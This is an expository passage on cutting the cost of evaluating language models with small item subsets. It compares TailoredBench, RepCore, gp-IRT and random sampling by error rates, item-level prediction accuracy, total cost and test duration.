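A new or private benchmark may have results from only a handful of models. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods using only ten earlier models. Several members of the team had also worked on TailoredBench. The comparison covers five benchmarks, including two from the original TailoredBench study, ARC Challenge and GSM8K. The table shows the average error across the five, in percentage points.

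| Items | Random sample | gp-IRT | TailoredBench | RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

TailoredBench had the lowest error with ten items, but from 30 items on it did worse than a random sample. The team says this is because TailoredBench discards the less similar earlier models, which leaves it with even fewer than ten models to learn from. That would also explain why its error hardly falls after 20 items, because extra items help little if the method can't identify representative ones.

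RepCore, the team's new method, gives every new model the same subset, and in this comparison that fixed subset beat a tailored one. RepCore groups items by the earlier models' internal numbers, which contain more detail than a record of right and wrong answers, so it needs access to some earlier models' internals.

*Learning More from Less* also tested the methods on newer models, drawing the ten earlier models from the 30 oldest in the collection. With 30 items, RepCore was off by 5.0 points, gp-IRT by 4.9 and a random sample by 6.0. Compared with the table, RepCore's lead over random sampling was slightly smaller and gp-IRT's was slightly larger. Newer models aren't always stronger than older ones, which may be why this result is less discouraging than Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's.

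Evaluators can also get around the shortage by using incomplete records. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes comparing models by the content of their responses, even if the models answered different questions. An evaluator could then use past results without first testing every earlier model on every item.

If a method could predict a model's result on each untested item, mapping the model's knowledge would also take much less testing. Current methods aren't accurate enough for that. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 6,511 difficult reasoning problems, RepCore used 50 answers to predict whether a model would get each item right, and 73% of its predictions were correct. On GSM8K, 89% were correct. A good score estimate doesn't guarantee good predictions for individual items, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. With 20 answers on BIG-Bench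 Hard, gp-IRT and RepCore estimated the overall score about equally well, but gp-IRT was right about roughly 63% of the items and RepCore about roughly 71%.

### Counting the whole cost

The number of items a new model answers reflects only part of the resources a tailored test uses. In their October 2026 survey, Ling and colleagues advise evaluators to count what it takes to build the subset, question the new model beforehand, run the test, estimate the full score and update the method later. They also recommend reporting items, model calls, human reviews and elapsed time separately, since a method can reduce one while increasing another.

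Whether tailoring saves answers overall can depend on whether past results are already available. Suppose nobody has published results for GSM8K, so an evaluator first tests 40 models on all 1,319 items, which takes 52,760 answers. Testing each new model on TailoredBench's 30 items instead of the full benchmark would save that many answers after 41 new models. But about 75 random items would give the same accuracy and require no past results. Compared with random items, TailoredBench saves only 45 answers per model, so it would need about 1,170 new models to make up for the initial testing. If past results are already available, as they are for benchmarks with public leaderboards, it saves answers from the first model on.

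A test can take longer even when it has fewer questions. TailoredBench needs only two rounds, one for the probe and one for the rest of the subset, and the model can answer all the questions in a round at once. An adaptive test that chooses one question at a time needs a separate round for each. If an agent takes ten minutes per question, such a test with 200 questions would take 33 hours, whereas She and Lin's system finishes all 519 questions in about three. Choosing questions in batches of 20 would cut the adaptive test to ten rounds, or under two hours if each batch runs in parallel, but the test couldn't use the answers from a batch to choose other questions in that batch.

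She and Lin's measurements show that the extra rounds would reduce error. With 200 questions, adaptive testing that measured several abilities was off by 1.03 points, a fixed subset by 1.40 and a random sample by 1.79. Any of the three could detect a five-point improvement, but a developer looking for a one-point improvement would probably need the full benchmark.

Ling and colleagues recommend a larger random sample when a method's requirements aren't met, for example because past results are missing. They think the main savings come during development, when a team tests many versions of a model and only needs to know which ones are worth pursuing. For published results, researchers often still have to run the full benchmark, because leaderboards and earlier studies report scores on all of it.
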